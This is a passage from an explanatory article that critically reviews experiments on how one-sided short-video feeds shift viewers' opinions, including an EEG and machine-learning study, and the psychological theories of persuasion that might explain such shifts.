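people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Because d is squared, an effect one fifth as large requires 25 times as many people.

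| Effect if everyone watches (standard deviations) | People per group | With a baseline rating | If only half watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 33 | 252 |
| 0.2 | 393 | 201 | 1,570 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 801 | 6,280 |

The third column is based on an assumed correlation of 0.7 between ratings before and after the videos. Adjusting for the first rating then multiplies the required number of participants by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The last column, which has no such adjustment, shows how free choice increases the required number. If half of the participants skip all the relevant clips, the average effect is half as large and the trial needs four times as many people. Incerti and colleagues calculated from their pilot that they needed about 500 people in total for the forced feeds and 6,000 for the free-choice feeds.

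The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would reliably find:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 / people per group)

A null result means little unless readers know the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. Liu and colleagues put theirs at 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy index from 0 to 1, so they would probably have detected any larger effect of the slanted recommender. For Gao's Douyin trial, with 250 people per group and no adjustment for earlier answers, the formula gives 0.25 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.1 standard deviations, a trial of that size would miss it about four times in five. Any significant estimate in the right direction would be at least 0.175, well above the true effect.

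## What did a week of only positive or only negative videos do?

In the experiment by Du and colleagues, viewers rated historical and fictional figures higher after six days of favorable videos and lower after six days of hostile ones. The two changes differed by about 0.56 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The team also used recordings of viewers' brain activity to predict which videos they had seen, but those results are much less certain.

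The 2024 preprint describes the methods in detail. The journal version, *EEG reveals the cognitive impact of polarized content in short video scenarios* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025), replaces "opinion polarization" with "content polarization", which better describes the slant of the videos.

### Six clips about each figure

Du and colleagues chose ten figures who were famous or controversial enough to attract both praise and criticism, but whom participants were unlikely to have strong opinions about already. Four were Thomas Edison, Isaac Newton, Christopher Columbus and Catherine the Great. Four came from Chinese history: the warlord Cao Cao, the general Xiang Yu, and the emperors Qin Shi Huang and Wu of Han. The other two were fictional criminals, Walter White from *Breaking Bad* and Michael Corleone from *The Godfather*.

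For each figure, the team collected 16 videos from Douyin and Bilibili and cut each to one minute. Three annotators rated how each video portrayed its subject, from 1 (most negative) to 5 (most positive). Videos with an average rating above 3 counted as positive, and those below 3 as negative.

The 24 participants were active users of short-video apps, aged 18 to 25, and each earned about $50. At the first lab session, they wore a cap of electrodes that recorded their EEG, the brain's electrical activity measured at the scalp. They watched 40 clips in random order. Half were about the figures, with one positive and one negative clip for each, and the rest were unrelated. Participants could skip the rest of a clip after 30 seconds. Afterwards they rated their overall impression of each figure and their familiarity with that person.

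The feeds began the next day. For each participant, the researchers randomly assigned every figure a positive or a negative feed. Every day for six days, participants had to watch 30 one-minute videos on a website the team had built. Ten were about the figures, one for each. They also answered a simple question about the content each day, and all of them got every answer right.

Each participant therefore saw only six clips about each figure, totalling at most six minutes over six days. Participants then returned to the lab, rated the figures again and watched another set of clips with the electrodes on.

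### How far the ratings moved

Ratings became more positive after a week of positive videos and more negative after a week of negative ones, and both changes were statistically significant. The averages come from the preprint, and the p-values and effect sizes come from the abstract of the journal version.

| Feed | Average before | Average after | Change | p-value | Effect size (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
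| Only positive | 3.543 | 3.714 | +0.171 | 0.046 | 0.308 |
| Only negative | 3.533 | 3.148 | -0.385 | 0.0000235 | 0.484 |

The changes differ by 0.556 points, or about 14% of the scale's 4-point range. Ratings on the unrelated distractor questions did not change significantly.

Du and colleagues report 230 viewer-figure pairs because they discarded one participant's data after a technical problem. But the averages in the table cannot be simple averages of 230 whole-number ratings. They fit exactly if all 24 participants are included, with 105 pairs in the positive feeds and 135 in the negative ones. The researchers may therefore have discarded only that participant's EEG recordings.

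If so, the 105 ratings after positive feeds rose by a total of 18 points, and the 135 ratings after negative feeds fell by a total of 52. The totals would be the same if about one in six ratings had risen by a point after positive feeds, nearly two in five had fallen by a point after negative feeds, and the rest had not changed. Some ratings probably moved in the opposite direction to the videos, so more of them must have changed than these fractions suggest.

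### How certain is the gap?

The ratings are not independent, because each viewer gave ten of them and everyone with a positive feed about Newton saw clips from the same small set. One suggestible viewer or one very persuasive clip can therefore affect several ratings.

The tiny p-value for the negative feeds doesn't appear to account for this. With 24 independent observations, an effect size of r = 0.484 would give a p-value of roughly 0.02 to 0.04, depending on how r was calculated. The test must have counted each viewer's many ratings separately, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

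In a more cautious test in the preprint, Du and colleagues calculated the changes separately for each figure and found a significant difference between positive and negative feeds (p = 0.0153). If that test used the ten figures' averages, as their description suggests, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from roughly 0.1 to 1 point, so the videos' effect could have been anywhere from slight to large.

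The direction of the effect is more certain. The average ratings of eight of the ten figures rose after positive videos and fell after negative ones. If the videos had no effect and each average was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more figures would show this pattern in only about one in 2,400 experiments. This calculation treats the figures as independent, which is only roughly true because the same people rated all of them.

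The random assignment also helps, because almost every viewer would have had some figures with positive feeds and some with negative ones. Someone who arrived at the second session in a bad mood might rate all ten figures lower, but that would barely affect the gap between the two groups of figures.

However, it would affect the two separate changes. No figure had a mixed feed or went without videos for the week, so we can't tell how ratings would have changed without the one-sided feeds. The first rating also came right after viewers saw one positive and one negative clip about each figure. Suppose those clips left a slightly favorable impression, and its fading over the week lowered all the later ratings by 0.107 points. The true effects would then be +0.278 and -0.278, so negative videos would have had no larger effect than positive ones.

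The answers to the distractor questions are some evidence against such a drift. But those questions were about things like Jackie Chan's performance in a film, and impressions of a film may not fade in the same way as impressions of Columbus. There are reasons to expect criticism to affect viewers more than praise, but this experiment alone does not establish that it did.

Viewers may also have guessed the purpose of the study despite the distractors, because the same ten names came up every day.

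### A scripted feed about unfamiliar figures

The website delivered one clip a day about each figure, no matter what the viewer had liked or skipped. The experiment therefore tested forced exposure to one-sided videos, not the effect of a recommender. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their setup differs from everyday viewing.

The choice of figures also limits the result. Participants rated their familiarity with the figures at 2.8 out of 5 on average before the feeds and 3.2 afterwards, so some of the shift may come from people learning about someone they barely knew. The researchers suggest that short videos could influence views of political issues and politicians in the same way, but they did not test any current politician or policy. Viewers with long-held opinions about a president may be harder to sway.

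Participants last rated the figures at the second lab session, so the experiment can't show how long the shift lasted after that.

### The two figures that broke the pattern

Emperor Wu of Han and Michael Corleone did not follow the pattern of the other eight. Du and colleagues suggest that their videos were less clearly positive or negative. They measured how well the three annotators agreed with Fleiss' kappa:

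kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two exceptions had the lowest scores, 0.251 for Emperor Wu and 0.270 for Corleone. Columbus had the highest, 0.728.

This explanation is plausible because the cutoff was an average rating of 3. A video that the annotators rated 2, 3 and 5 would count as positive even though one of them thought it was negative, and a feed of such videos would be only weakly one-sided.

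But kappa is an imperfect guide because it counts every difference in rating as equal disagreement. If two annotators give a video a 4 and a 5, both find it favorable, yet this counts as much disagreement as a 1 and a 5. Xiang Yu's videos had a kappa of just 0.321, and his ratings still moved as expected.

Chance could also explain the two exceptions among the ten figures, because each figure had only about a dozen viewers per feed. The reported p-value for positive feeds implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 points. With that much variation, the average of 11 viewers would fail to rise after positive videos about a quarter of the time, even if the videos worked equally well for every figure.

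### Likes and viewing time

Neither likes nor viewing time indicated which feed a viewer had been given. Participants liked a significantly smaller share of the clips about the figures at the second lab session than at the first. This drop occurred after both positive and negative feeds and for both favorable and hostile clips. Viewing time fell slightly after positive feeds, with no notable difference between the two kinds of feed.

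Du and colleagues attribute the drop in likes to participants tiring of repetitive videos. That may be right, since participants had by then seen each figure every day for almost a week. But the second session also used different clips, and the novelty of the lab may have worn off. The experiment had no group that watched unrelated videos all week, so it cannot separate these causes.

Likes and viewing times were similar after both kinds of feed, so a platform that tracked only engagement could miss the shift in opinion. However, the sample may have been too small to reveal a modest difference in liking or viewing time, and participants in the lab had to watch at least half of every clip.

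### Brain activity after the feeds

The EEG analysis tested whether viewers' brains responded differently to clips after a week of praise than after a week of criticism. All participants watched the same clips in the lab, so a consistent difference between the feeds should come from the preceding week.

Du and colleagues divided the signal from each of 62 electrodes into five frequency bands. The slowest is delta (0.5 to 4 cycles per second), followed by theta, alpha and beta, and the fastest is gamma (30 to 50). For each band, they calculated a quantity called differential entropy:

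DE = −∫ P(f) log P(f) df

P(f) is the signal's power at frequency f. The result depends on how strong the signal is within the band and how evenly its power is spread. The researchers then correlated this result with the direction of the feed.

After positive feeds, viewers tended to have more delta activity and less gamma activity when they watched clips about the same figure. After negative feeds, they had less delta and more gamma. Du and colleagues interpret the extra delta as greater involvement of unconscious processes, and the extra gamma as more active recall and stronger emotion.

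The correlations do not justify these interpretations. The researchers cite earlier work that found more delta waves in the frontal lobe during unconsciousness, but their viewers were awake, and the same brain rhythm can accompany different mental states. Blinks and eye movements can also add slow activity to the recording, and tense facial muscles can add fast activity. The team asked participants to keep still and removed such artifacts from the data, though some may have remained.

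Gamma activity has no single meaning either. In *Cognitive–Affective Dynamics of Political Attitude Polarization*, Li and Xu (2025) recorded the brain activity of 70 people as they judged a COVID-19 vaccine mandate. Supporters of the mandate had more gamma activity over the right prefrontal cortex, which Li and Xu interpreted as a sign of attention and of weighing values. In the other experiment, higher gamma activity was associated with a week of hostile videos. The findings are compatible because the experiments compared different things, but researchers can't infer what a viewer feels from gamma activity alone.

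The number of tests is also a problem. Five bands at 62 electrodes give 310 correlations, and about 16 of these would be significant at the 5% level even if the feeds had no effect on the brain. The preprint reports no correction for this. Neighboring electrodes pick up much of the same activity, so false positives tend to appear in clusters that look like a real pattern.

Du and colleagues then split the clips by whether viewers had liked them and by whether they had watched more than 90% of each one. For liked clips, positive feeds were associated with stronger activity in several bands, including theta at the front of the head. The delta and gamma pattern appeared again for clips above the 90% threshold. For clips below it, the significant correlations were in the theta band.

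These splits add hundreds more tests. They also depend on choices viewers made after the week of videos. If the feed affected which clips people liked, the liked clips from the two groups are not comparable, even though viewers were randomly assigned.

The EEG results are best treated as a hypothesis for a larger study, which could choose one frequency band and a few electrodes in advance and check whether the same difference appears. The researchers suggest that EEG may reveal effects that viewers are unaware of, but they did not ask viewers whether they had noticed any change in their opinions.

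### Can software tell which feed a viewer had?

Du and colleagues also trained software to predict, for each viewer and figure, whether the feed had been positive or negative. Every feed in the experiment was one-sided, so the results do not show whether the software could distinguish a one-sided feed from a balanced one.

The software was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. It could use viewers' likes, viewing time, ratings of the figure before and after the feeds, and EEG recordings from both lab sessions. The researchers randomly divided the 230 pairs into five parts, trained the software on four and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested it on every part.

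| Information used | Accuracy | Approximate number correct out of 230 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.552 | 127 | 0.533 |
| Viewing time | 0.547 | 126 | 0.520 |
| Likes and viewing time | 0.497 | 114 | 0.505 |
| Ratings | 0.592 | 136 | 0.662 |
| EEG | 0.641 | 147 | 0.672 |
| Ratings and EEG | 0.622 | 143 | 0.677 |
| Likes and EEG | 0.627 | 144 | 0.670 |
| Likes and ratings | 0.607 | 140 | 0.630 |
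| Likes, ratings and EEG | 0.647 | 149 | 0.687 |

The AUC is the probability that the software ranks a randomly chosen pair from one kind of feed above a randomly chosen pair from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

Likes and viewing time together did no better than chance. The best combination of measures was right about 64.7% of pairs, only one or two more pairs than EEG alone.

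Guessing will sometimes score above 50%, so accuracy has to be clearly higher to count as evidence. According to *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images*, accuracy on 200 samples of two kinds must exceed 56% to be significant at the 5% level, 58% at the 1% level and 61% at the 0.1% level. With 230 samples, the thresholds would be slightly lower. By these thresholds, EEG and the ratings beat chance, but likes and viewing time do not clearly do so.

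But the benchmark assumes that the samples are independent and that the two kinds are equally common. If negative feeds did outnumber positive ones by 135 to 105, software that always guessed "negative" would have been right for between 54% and 59% of the 230 pairs left after the team removed one viewer. The ratings, at 59.2%, were barely more accurate than that, while EEG was still more accurate, but by a smaller margin than against the benchmark.

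It makes sense that the ratings performed poorly, since the average shift was so small. If a viewer rated Newton 4 both before and after the feed, it is hard to tell from those ratings which videos the viewer saw.

Du and colleagues conclude in the journal version that brain responses are "even more effective" at detecting exposure than self-reports or behavior. The results give some support to the comparison with behavior, but the difference between EEG and self-reports is too small to show which is better. Classification from EEG was correct for about 11 more of the 230 pairs than classification from the ratings, and the AUCs are almost identical. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the five-point difference could easily be chance.

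The F1 score combines the share of the software's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. For EEG, it fell from 0.682 in the preprint to 0.639 in the journal version, although accuracy and AUC stayed the same. Likes alone also had an F1 score of 0.682 in the preprint. Software that always gave the same answer could score 0.67 on evenly split data, so F1 is a poor guide to whether the method works.

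### Would it work on new viewers?

Because the pairs were divided at random, the software trained and tested on the same people. On average, eight of a viewer's ten pairs were in the training data when the software predicted the other two. It could learn how a particular person's brain activity differed between the feeds and apply that to the same person, so it might be less accurate on someone new.

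In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) tested a model that distinguishes EEG recordings of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of people without it. Accuracy was 99.8% when segments from the same person appeared in both the training and test data, but fell to 53.0%, close to chance, when the model was tested only on new people. The model had apparently learned to recognize individuals.

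That example is harsher than the short-video experiment because each person in the example had only one correct label. In the experiment, a viewer could have a positive feed about one figure and a negative feed about another. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* that recognizing a person in such data does not reveal the correct label. New people are still harder to predict because the same mental state can look different in different brains.

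A second test by Brookshire and colleagues is closer to this case. Their model was trained to detect epileptic seizures in recordings that included both seizures and normal activity from each patient. Accuracy was 79.1% when the same patients appeared in the training and test data, and 65.1% on new patients. The drop could be smaller or larger for the short-video experiment, which used different recordings and software. But accuracy there was only 64.1%, so even a moderate drop would leave it little better than guessing.

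The choice of EEG data raises another doubt, because the correlations that Du and colleagues emphasize were in the delta and gamma bands, but the software used the alpha band at a single electrode in the middle of the forehead. The researchers justify this with earlier work linking alpha activity and the frontal lobe to emotion and thought. They also tried several types of model before settling on XGBoost.

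If the researchers made either choice after seeing which option worked best on all 230 pairs, the reported accuracy would be too high. With 310 combinations of band and electrode, some would predict the feed fairly well by luck. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) advises selecting such features separately within each round of training, so that the test data cannot influence the choice. The preprint does not describe such a step.

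A different shortcut, recognizing the video rather than the emotion, seems less of a concern. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, studied three systems that predict emotions from EEG. Each video in their datasets had a fixed emotion label, so recognizing the video was enough to get the right answer. The systems' accuracy was 2 to 44 percentage points lower on new people watching new videos than on new people watching videos used in training.

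In the short-video experiment, viewers with positive and negative feeds watched the same clips in the lab, so recognizing the clip would not help the software much in telling the two groups apart. It is unclear whether the software would work with other clips or other figures. Researchers could find out by training it on some viewers and figures, then testing it on new viewers watching clips about a different figure.

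## Why would one-sided videos change a judgment?

Du and colleagues found that ratings shifted toward the views in the videos, but their experiment doesn't show why. A hostile clip about Columbus may teach viewers something new, leave out his defenders' replies, repeat an accusation until it feels familiar, or pair his name with ominous music. Psychologists have studied these possible causes separately, mostly outside feeds, in mock trials, number-guessing games and tests of single political ads.

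### Averaging an old opinion with new clips

Some patterns that look psychological follow from the way people combine old and new information. The American psychologist Norman Anderson proposed that people average everything they know about a subject, including the opinion they started with. Each piece of information has a scale value (how favorable it is) and a weight (how much it counts). *Modeling Emotional Valence Integration From Voice and Touch*, which applies the theory to emotional signals from two senses, uses this formula:

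new rating = (w₀s₀ + Σ wᵢsᵢ) / (w₀ + Σ wᵢ)

Here s₀ is the earlier opinion and w₀ its weight, while sᵢ and wᵢ are the value and weight of clip i.

Suppose a viewer rates a public figure 3.5 out of 5, and this opinion has a weight of 10. The viewer then watches six clips with a weight of 1 each, and the new rating is the weighted average. If all six clips are hostile, with a value of 2 each, the rating falls to (35 + 12) / 16 = 2.94. If all six are favorable, with a value of 4 each, it rises to (35 + 24) / 16 = 3.69. The fall of 0.56 is three times the rise of 0.19, although all the clips have the same weight, because the original rating is 1.5 points away from the hostile clips and only 0.5 points away from the favorable ones.

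| Weight of earlier opinion | After six clips worth 2 | After six clips worth 4 | After three of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 3.69 | 3.31 |
| 50 | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.45 |

The second row could describe someone who has followed a president for years. For this viewer, the same clips move the rating by only -0.16 or +0.05. The last column shows that even a balanced feed can lower a rating, because its clips average 3 and the viewer started above 3.

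Averaging could explain why negative videos moved ratings more than twice as far as positive ones in the experiment by Du and colleagues. If the negative and positive clips had values of 1.6 and 4.4, equally far from neutral, and the earlier opinion had a weight of 24, the formula gives changes of about -0.39 and +0.17, almost exactly what they observed. This match isn't evidence that viewers average, since two freely chosen numbers can fit two results. But it shows that negative videos could move ratings further even if viewers gave criticism no extra weight.

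The formula also limits how far mild praise can raise a rating. Sixty clips worth 4 each would raise the first viewer to 3.93, and no number of them would push the rating above 4. A fan who starts at 5 would drop to 4.63 after six such clips. If viewers instead added up good points, praise could never lower a rating, so researchers could test the two theories by showing mild praise to fans and seeing whether their ratings fall.

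Knowing more about a subject can make an earlier opinion count for more or for less. In *A Varying-Parameter Averaging Model of On-Line Brand Evaluations*, Johar, Jedidi and Jacoby (1997) let people choose which facts to read about a new brand and recorded their evaluations as they read. New facts counted for more among people who knew that type of product well, perhaps because they could tell which facts mattered. These people had expertise but no settled opinion, because the brand was new. Similarly, a historian might learn a lot from a clip about an obscure general and nothing from one about Newton.

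Later facts also tended to affect judgments more than earlier ones, especially among people who knew less about the product. If the same holds for feeds, the last few clips before a survey could affect the answers more than earlier clips do.

### New arguments

Persuasive arguments theory comes from research on group discussion. When people who lean the same way talk, they often end up leaning further. In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur argued that this happens because each person hears reasons they hadn't thought of. In one of their experiments, learning what others had chosen changed people's own choices only if they had a chance to think of reasons for those choices.

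*Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (Banisch and Shamon, 2022) describes computer models that apply this idea. In these models, an opinion is the balance of the arguments someone holds for and against a subject, and it changes only when that person adopts a new argument. Someone with three arguments on each side is neutral. Six hostile clips that all make the same two new points would leave that person with three arguments for and five against, and another six clips repeating them would change nothing.

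The theory therefore predicts that a feed's effect depends on how many new arguments it contains, not on how many clips. The effect should be largest for unfamiliar subjects and level off as new arguments run out. The rise in familiarity that Du and colleagues recorded is compatible with these predictions, but they didn't ask viewers which arguments they had learned.

Whether a one-sided message persuades better than a two-sided one can depend on what the audience already believes. Near the end of the Second World War, Carl Hovland's research team played American soldiers one of two radio programs arguing that the war with Japan would be long. One program gave only that side, and the other also mentioned opposing arguments. The one-sided program worked better on men who already expected a long war, while the two-sided one worked better on those who didn't. A feed of pure praise may therefore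 strengthen supporters' views but persuade skeptics less than a feed that mentions some faults.

### The videos that viewers don't see

Viewers could protect themselves from a one-sided feed by adjusting for what it leaves out, but experiments suggest that many people don't, even when they know something is missing.

In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) asked students to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff in various legal cases. The jurors had read both sides' arguments. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers repeatedly told them that they were seeing only one side. The arguments added no facts to a background summary that everyone received, so students could have guessed much of what the other side would say.

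The students' predictions still leaned towards the side they had read. On average, they predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading only the plaintiff's arguments, 9.5 after reading only the defendant's, and 11.3 after reading both. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments, which suggests that one-sided feeds may matter most for truly controversial subjects.

In another experiment, actors delivered the arguments on video for nearly four minutes per side, and the gap between the two one-sided groups grew from 2.8 votes to 4.9. This increase doesn't show that video is more misleading, because the video arguments were longer and covered only two of the six cases. When a different group of students read about those two cases on paper, the gap was 7.1 votes.

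That group also tested a remedy. It first asked half of its students whether they expected the missing side's arguments to be weaker or stronger, and among those students the gap was only 2.7 votes. They expected the missing arguments to be almost as strong as the ones they had read, so the other students had probably overlooked the missing side rather than dismissed it as weak.

Students who saw one side also gave narrower ranges around their predictions, a sign of greater confidence, although their predictions were generally less accurate. A feed might also make viewers more certain without making their opinions more extreme, and a single rating from 1 to 5 would not measure that change. But Brenner and colleagues asked students to predict other people's votes, and a student could misjudge the jury without changing their own mind about the case.

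*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) found a similar error in a task with a correct answer and a cash reward. A computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. They first saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, and added others only if there were fewer than three. This works like a personalized feed that mostly confirms a first impression, except that participants knew the rule and had answered questions about it.

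In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. They could infer that the two hidden numbers were below 100 and would average 70, so the best estimate of the overall average was 110. Their median answer was 120, compared with 110 in a control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number.

The middling answer is an average across people who responded differently. Enke looked for a typical strategy in each person's answers and found that 60% of participants either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. In a feed experiment, a small average shift could likewise come from some viewers taking the feed at face value and others discounting it.

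Feedback on earlier mistakes didn't reduce the error, but a short reminder about the hidden numbers cut it by about half. The error grew when the arithmetic became harder, even though the hidden numbers were no harder to infer. Enke concludes that many people never think of the missing information, especially when they are busy with the information they can see. Fast scrolling may have a similar effect, and nobody tells app users what the recommender left out.

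### Repetition and association

Repeated exposure can change an opinion without any new argument. In 1968, Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented written characters and photographs of faces, some only once or twice and others up to 25 times. People tended to rate the ones they saw more often more favorably. This "mere exposure" effect predicts that viewers will rate a public figure more favorably simply because the name keeps appearing, regardless of the videos' content.

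Du and colleagues showed every figure once a day in both kinds of feed, so mere exposure should have raised both sets of ratings equally and cannot explain the gap between the feeds. Ratings fell after hostile videos, so any exposure effect must have been weaker than the effect of the videos' content.

Repeated claims can also come to seem truer. In a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino, students judged plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. With each session, they rated the repeated statements as more likely to be true, including those that were false. This "illusory truth" effect predicts that ten clips making the same accusation would be more convincing than one, whereas the argument models predict that the repeats would add nothing.

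Feelings can also spread from one thing to another that appears with it, which is called evaluative conditioning. In 1958, Arthur and Carolyn Staats showed students the names of nationalities, such as "Dutch" and "Swedish", while reading other words aloud. Students later rated a nationality as more pleasant if its name had appeared with pleasant words. A short video can likewise pair a politician with music, facial expressions and color. A feed could therefore lower viewers' ratings of a politician even if they remember none of its criticism.

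### Bad news and blame

Negativity bias is the tendency for bad information to attract more attention or have more influence than equally strong good information. In a 1980 experiment, Susan Fiske had people look at slides of strangers behaving well or badly. Both bad behavior and extreme behavior held participants' attention longer and counted more in their judgments. Since bad behavior is often also extreme or unusual, it can be hard to tell which property matters.

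In the averaging formula, a negativity bias gives hostile clips a larger weight. If each of the six clips worth 2 has a weight of 1, the rating falls from 3.5 to 2.94. If each has a weight of 2, it falls to 2.68. But not all theories predict this bias. *Understanding audiovisual affective processing* contrasts accounts in which negative signals have more influence with others in which positive signals matter too, because both can be relevant to a person's goals.

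Researchers could test for a negativity bias by choosing figures whom viewers initially rate 3 and clips equally far above and below 3. Without the bias, the formula predicts equal changes in both directions.

Hostile wording can make viewers angry without clearly changing their opinions. *Threat and blame frames in political rhetoric about societal issues* (Van der Plas, Todorova and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2017 experiment in which 1,825 Dutch adults each watched one 100-second clip about immigration, climate change or health care. Some clips described the issue neutrally, some stressed its dangers, and some blamed someone for it. The images and the narrator's voice were as similar as possible across versions, so any difference in viewers' responses should come mainly from the words.

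Both kinds of hostile wording, threats and blame, made viewers angrier than the neutral version did, and blame increased anger more. Neither significantly increased fear or changed how important viewers considered the issue. Viewers were less willing to share clips that blamed someone. The abstract also reports that viewers agreed more with the threat and blame clips, but the results section gives no estimate for this.

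The evidence on political attitudes is weaker. Viewers who felt more negative emotion also tended to rate the anti-immigration Party for Freedom more favorably. But the researchers randomly assigned the clips, not the emotions, so viewers' existing views may have caused some of the anger. Other results on party ratings depend on how wording, emotion and issue importance combine. Van der Plas and colleagues advise caution about one of these patterns because it was only marginally significant.

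They also scanned the brains of 27 people watching such clips. Activity in a frontal area involved in following stories was less alike across viewers during threat and blame clips than during neutral ones. During blame clips, this activity differed more between people who disagreed about the Party for Freedom. They call this "neural polarization", but it isn't issue polarization or affective polarization, because two viewers' brains can respond differently to a clip without their opinions moving apart.

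These results suggest that recommenders may not always promote videos that provoke outrage. A clip that angers viewers may hold their attention but get fewer shares, so whether a recommender promotes it would depend on how much weight it gives to each. However, participants in the scanner shared clips by pressing a button repeatedly within two seconds, which is quite unlike sending a video to a friend.

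### The presenter and the medium

A message's effect can depend on who delivers it. According to Birnbaum, Wong and Wong (1976), earlier researchers proposed averaging models in which a source's credibility determines the weight of its information. If two countries report different numbers of aircraft lost in a battle, a reader's estimate should fall closer to the figure from the country they trust more. A feed full of trusted creators should therefore move opinions further than one full of strangers, even if the clips make the same points.

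A speaker's appearance may also matter. In *More than scientists*, a study of climate change videos, the speakers' characteristics explained over 21% of the variation in how motivated the same viewer felt after different videos. Older, attractive men filmed in nature were the most motivating. Message length, sentence length and similar measures explained about 3%. But these measures capture little of an argument's quality, so the study doesn't show that the speakers mattered more than what they said.

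Video may also direct attention to the speaker. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news?* describes research by James Druckman on the 1960 debate between John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon. People who watched the debate relied more on the candidates' personal traits when judging them than people who only listened.

However, moving images add less to persuasion than many people assume. In *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*, Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) tested 48 political ads and 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19 on 7,609 Americans. For each message, participants watched the video, read a detailed transcript or saw nothing.

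| Outcome (in standard deviations) | Political ads | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the events happened, video compared with text | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Agreement with the message, video compared with text | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Agreement with the message, text compared with nothing | +0.07 | +0.14 |

Watching a senator call for free college, rather than reading the transcript, makes people more confident that the senator said it but hardly more likely to agree. They may be more confident because video is easier to take in, and people tend to judge easily processed information as truer. The transcript alone had roughly half the video's total effect on agreement, which suggests that much of the persuasion comes from the content.

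Wittenberg and colleagues think they may have overstated video's advantage, because they compared it with transcripts, and a well-written article could be more persuasive. But participants received one message at a time and didn't choose it from a feed. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo, as quoted by MIT News, that video may catch people's attention more as they scroll. Video could therefore change more minds in total by reaching more people, even if it is barely more persuasive per viewer.

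A video may teach people something without affecting what they plan to do. *Examining the Persuasive Effects of Health Communication in Short Videos*, a systematic review, describes research in which storytelling changed how people saw the threat of influenza more than plain information did, but was no better at changing their intentions or behavior.

### When viewers push back

Viewers may also reject the claims they see in a feed. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one with evidence that it deters murder and one with evidence that it doesn't. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and both groups reported that their views had become stronger. Because of this tendency, known as biased processing, even a balanced feed could make people disagree more.

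Banisch and Shamon added biased processing to their argument model and compared it with survey data on six ways of generating electricity. The model reproduced the spread of real opinions well when the bias was moderate and people also received a lot of balanced information from outside their circle. This supports the mechanism, but other models might fit the same data, and feelings about political figures may work differently from opinions about energy technologies.

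Political opinions can also affect how people process the same video. *Conservative and liberal attitudes drive polarized neural responses to political content* reports brain scans of Americans watching news clips, campaign ads and speeches about immigration. Their brain activity differed depending on whether their views on immigration leaned liberal or conservative.

Resistance can shrink an attitude shift or reverse it. If viewers distrust a clip and give it less weight, the rating still moves in the clip's direction, but less far. The averaging formula produces a reversal only if the clip brings something else to mind. Suppose each of the six favorable clips, worth 4 each, reminds the viewer of an equally weighted objection worth 1. The rating then falls from 3.5 to 2.95, about as far as it fell after six hostile clips. Obvious propaganda may provoke such objections, which could help explain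 the backlash against Chinese state media that Incerti and colleagues found.

### What feed experiments can separate

Most feed experiments change several of these influences at once. The favorable clips about Newton probably contained more good arguments, warmer music and more admiring narrators than the hostile ones, and they left out his faults. Any of these could have raised the ratings. Researchers could separate them by changing one element at a time:

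| Mechanism | Change to the feed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments | Six arguments, or one argument in six versions | Larger shift with six arguments |
| Illusory truth | The same claim six times, or once | Stronger belief after six times |
| Neglect of missing videos | A question about how strong the other side is | Smaller shift with the question |
| Evaluative conditioning | The same script with cheerful or ominous music | Ratings follow the music |
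| Liking for the presenter | The same script read by different people | Ratings follow the presenter's appeal |
| Resistance | The same feed for supporters and opponents | Opponents move away from the message |

These tests could still mislead. Ominous music can make an ambiguous sentence sound like an accusation, changing the argument as well as the mood. Asking participants about the other side might also reveal the study's purpose.

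Experiments that alter a recommender are even worse at isolating a mechanism. Liu and colleagues' slanted recommender changed the mix of arguments, claims and presenters at the same time. A result near zero could mean that none of these mattered, or that persuasion and resistance canceled out. For example, if ratings fall by 0.3 points among the 60% of viewers persuaded by hostile clips and rise by 0.45 among the 40% annoyed by them, the average change is zero.

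## Do larger trials with short videos find the same shift?

Several larger trials have also found that short videos shift viewers' judgments, usually by a few percent of the rating scale. In the largest trial, clips by pro-China influencers improved Americans' opinion of China, but favorable clips from Chinese state media worsened it. A week-long trial with partisan TikToks detected no change in political attitudes, but it was small and could have missed a shift like the one for China. Researchers picked the videos in all of these trials, whereas Liu and colleagues altered the recommendations on an imitation of YouTube.

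### Four minutes of clips about China

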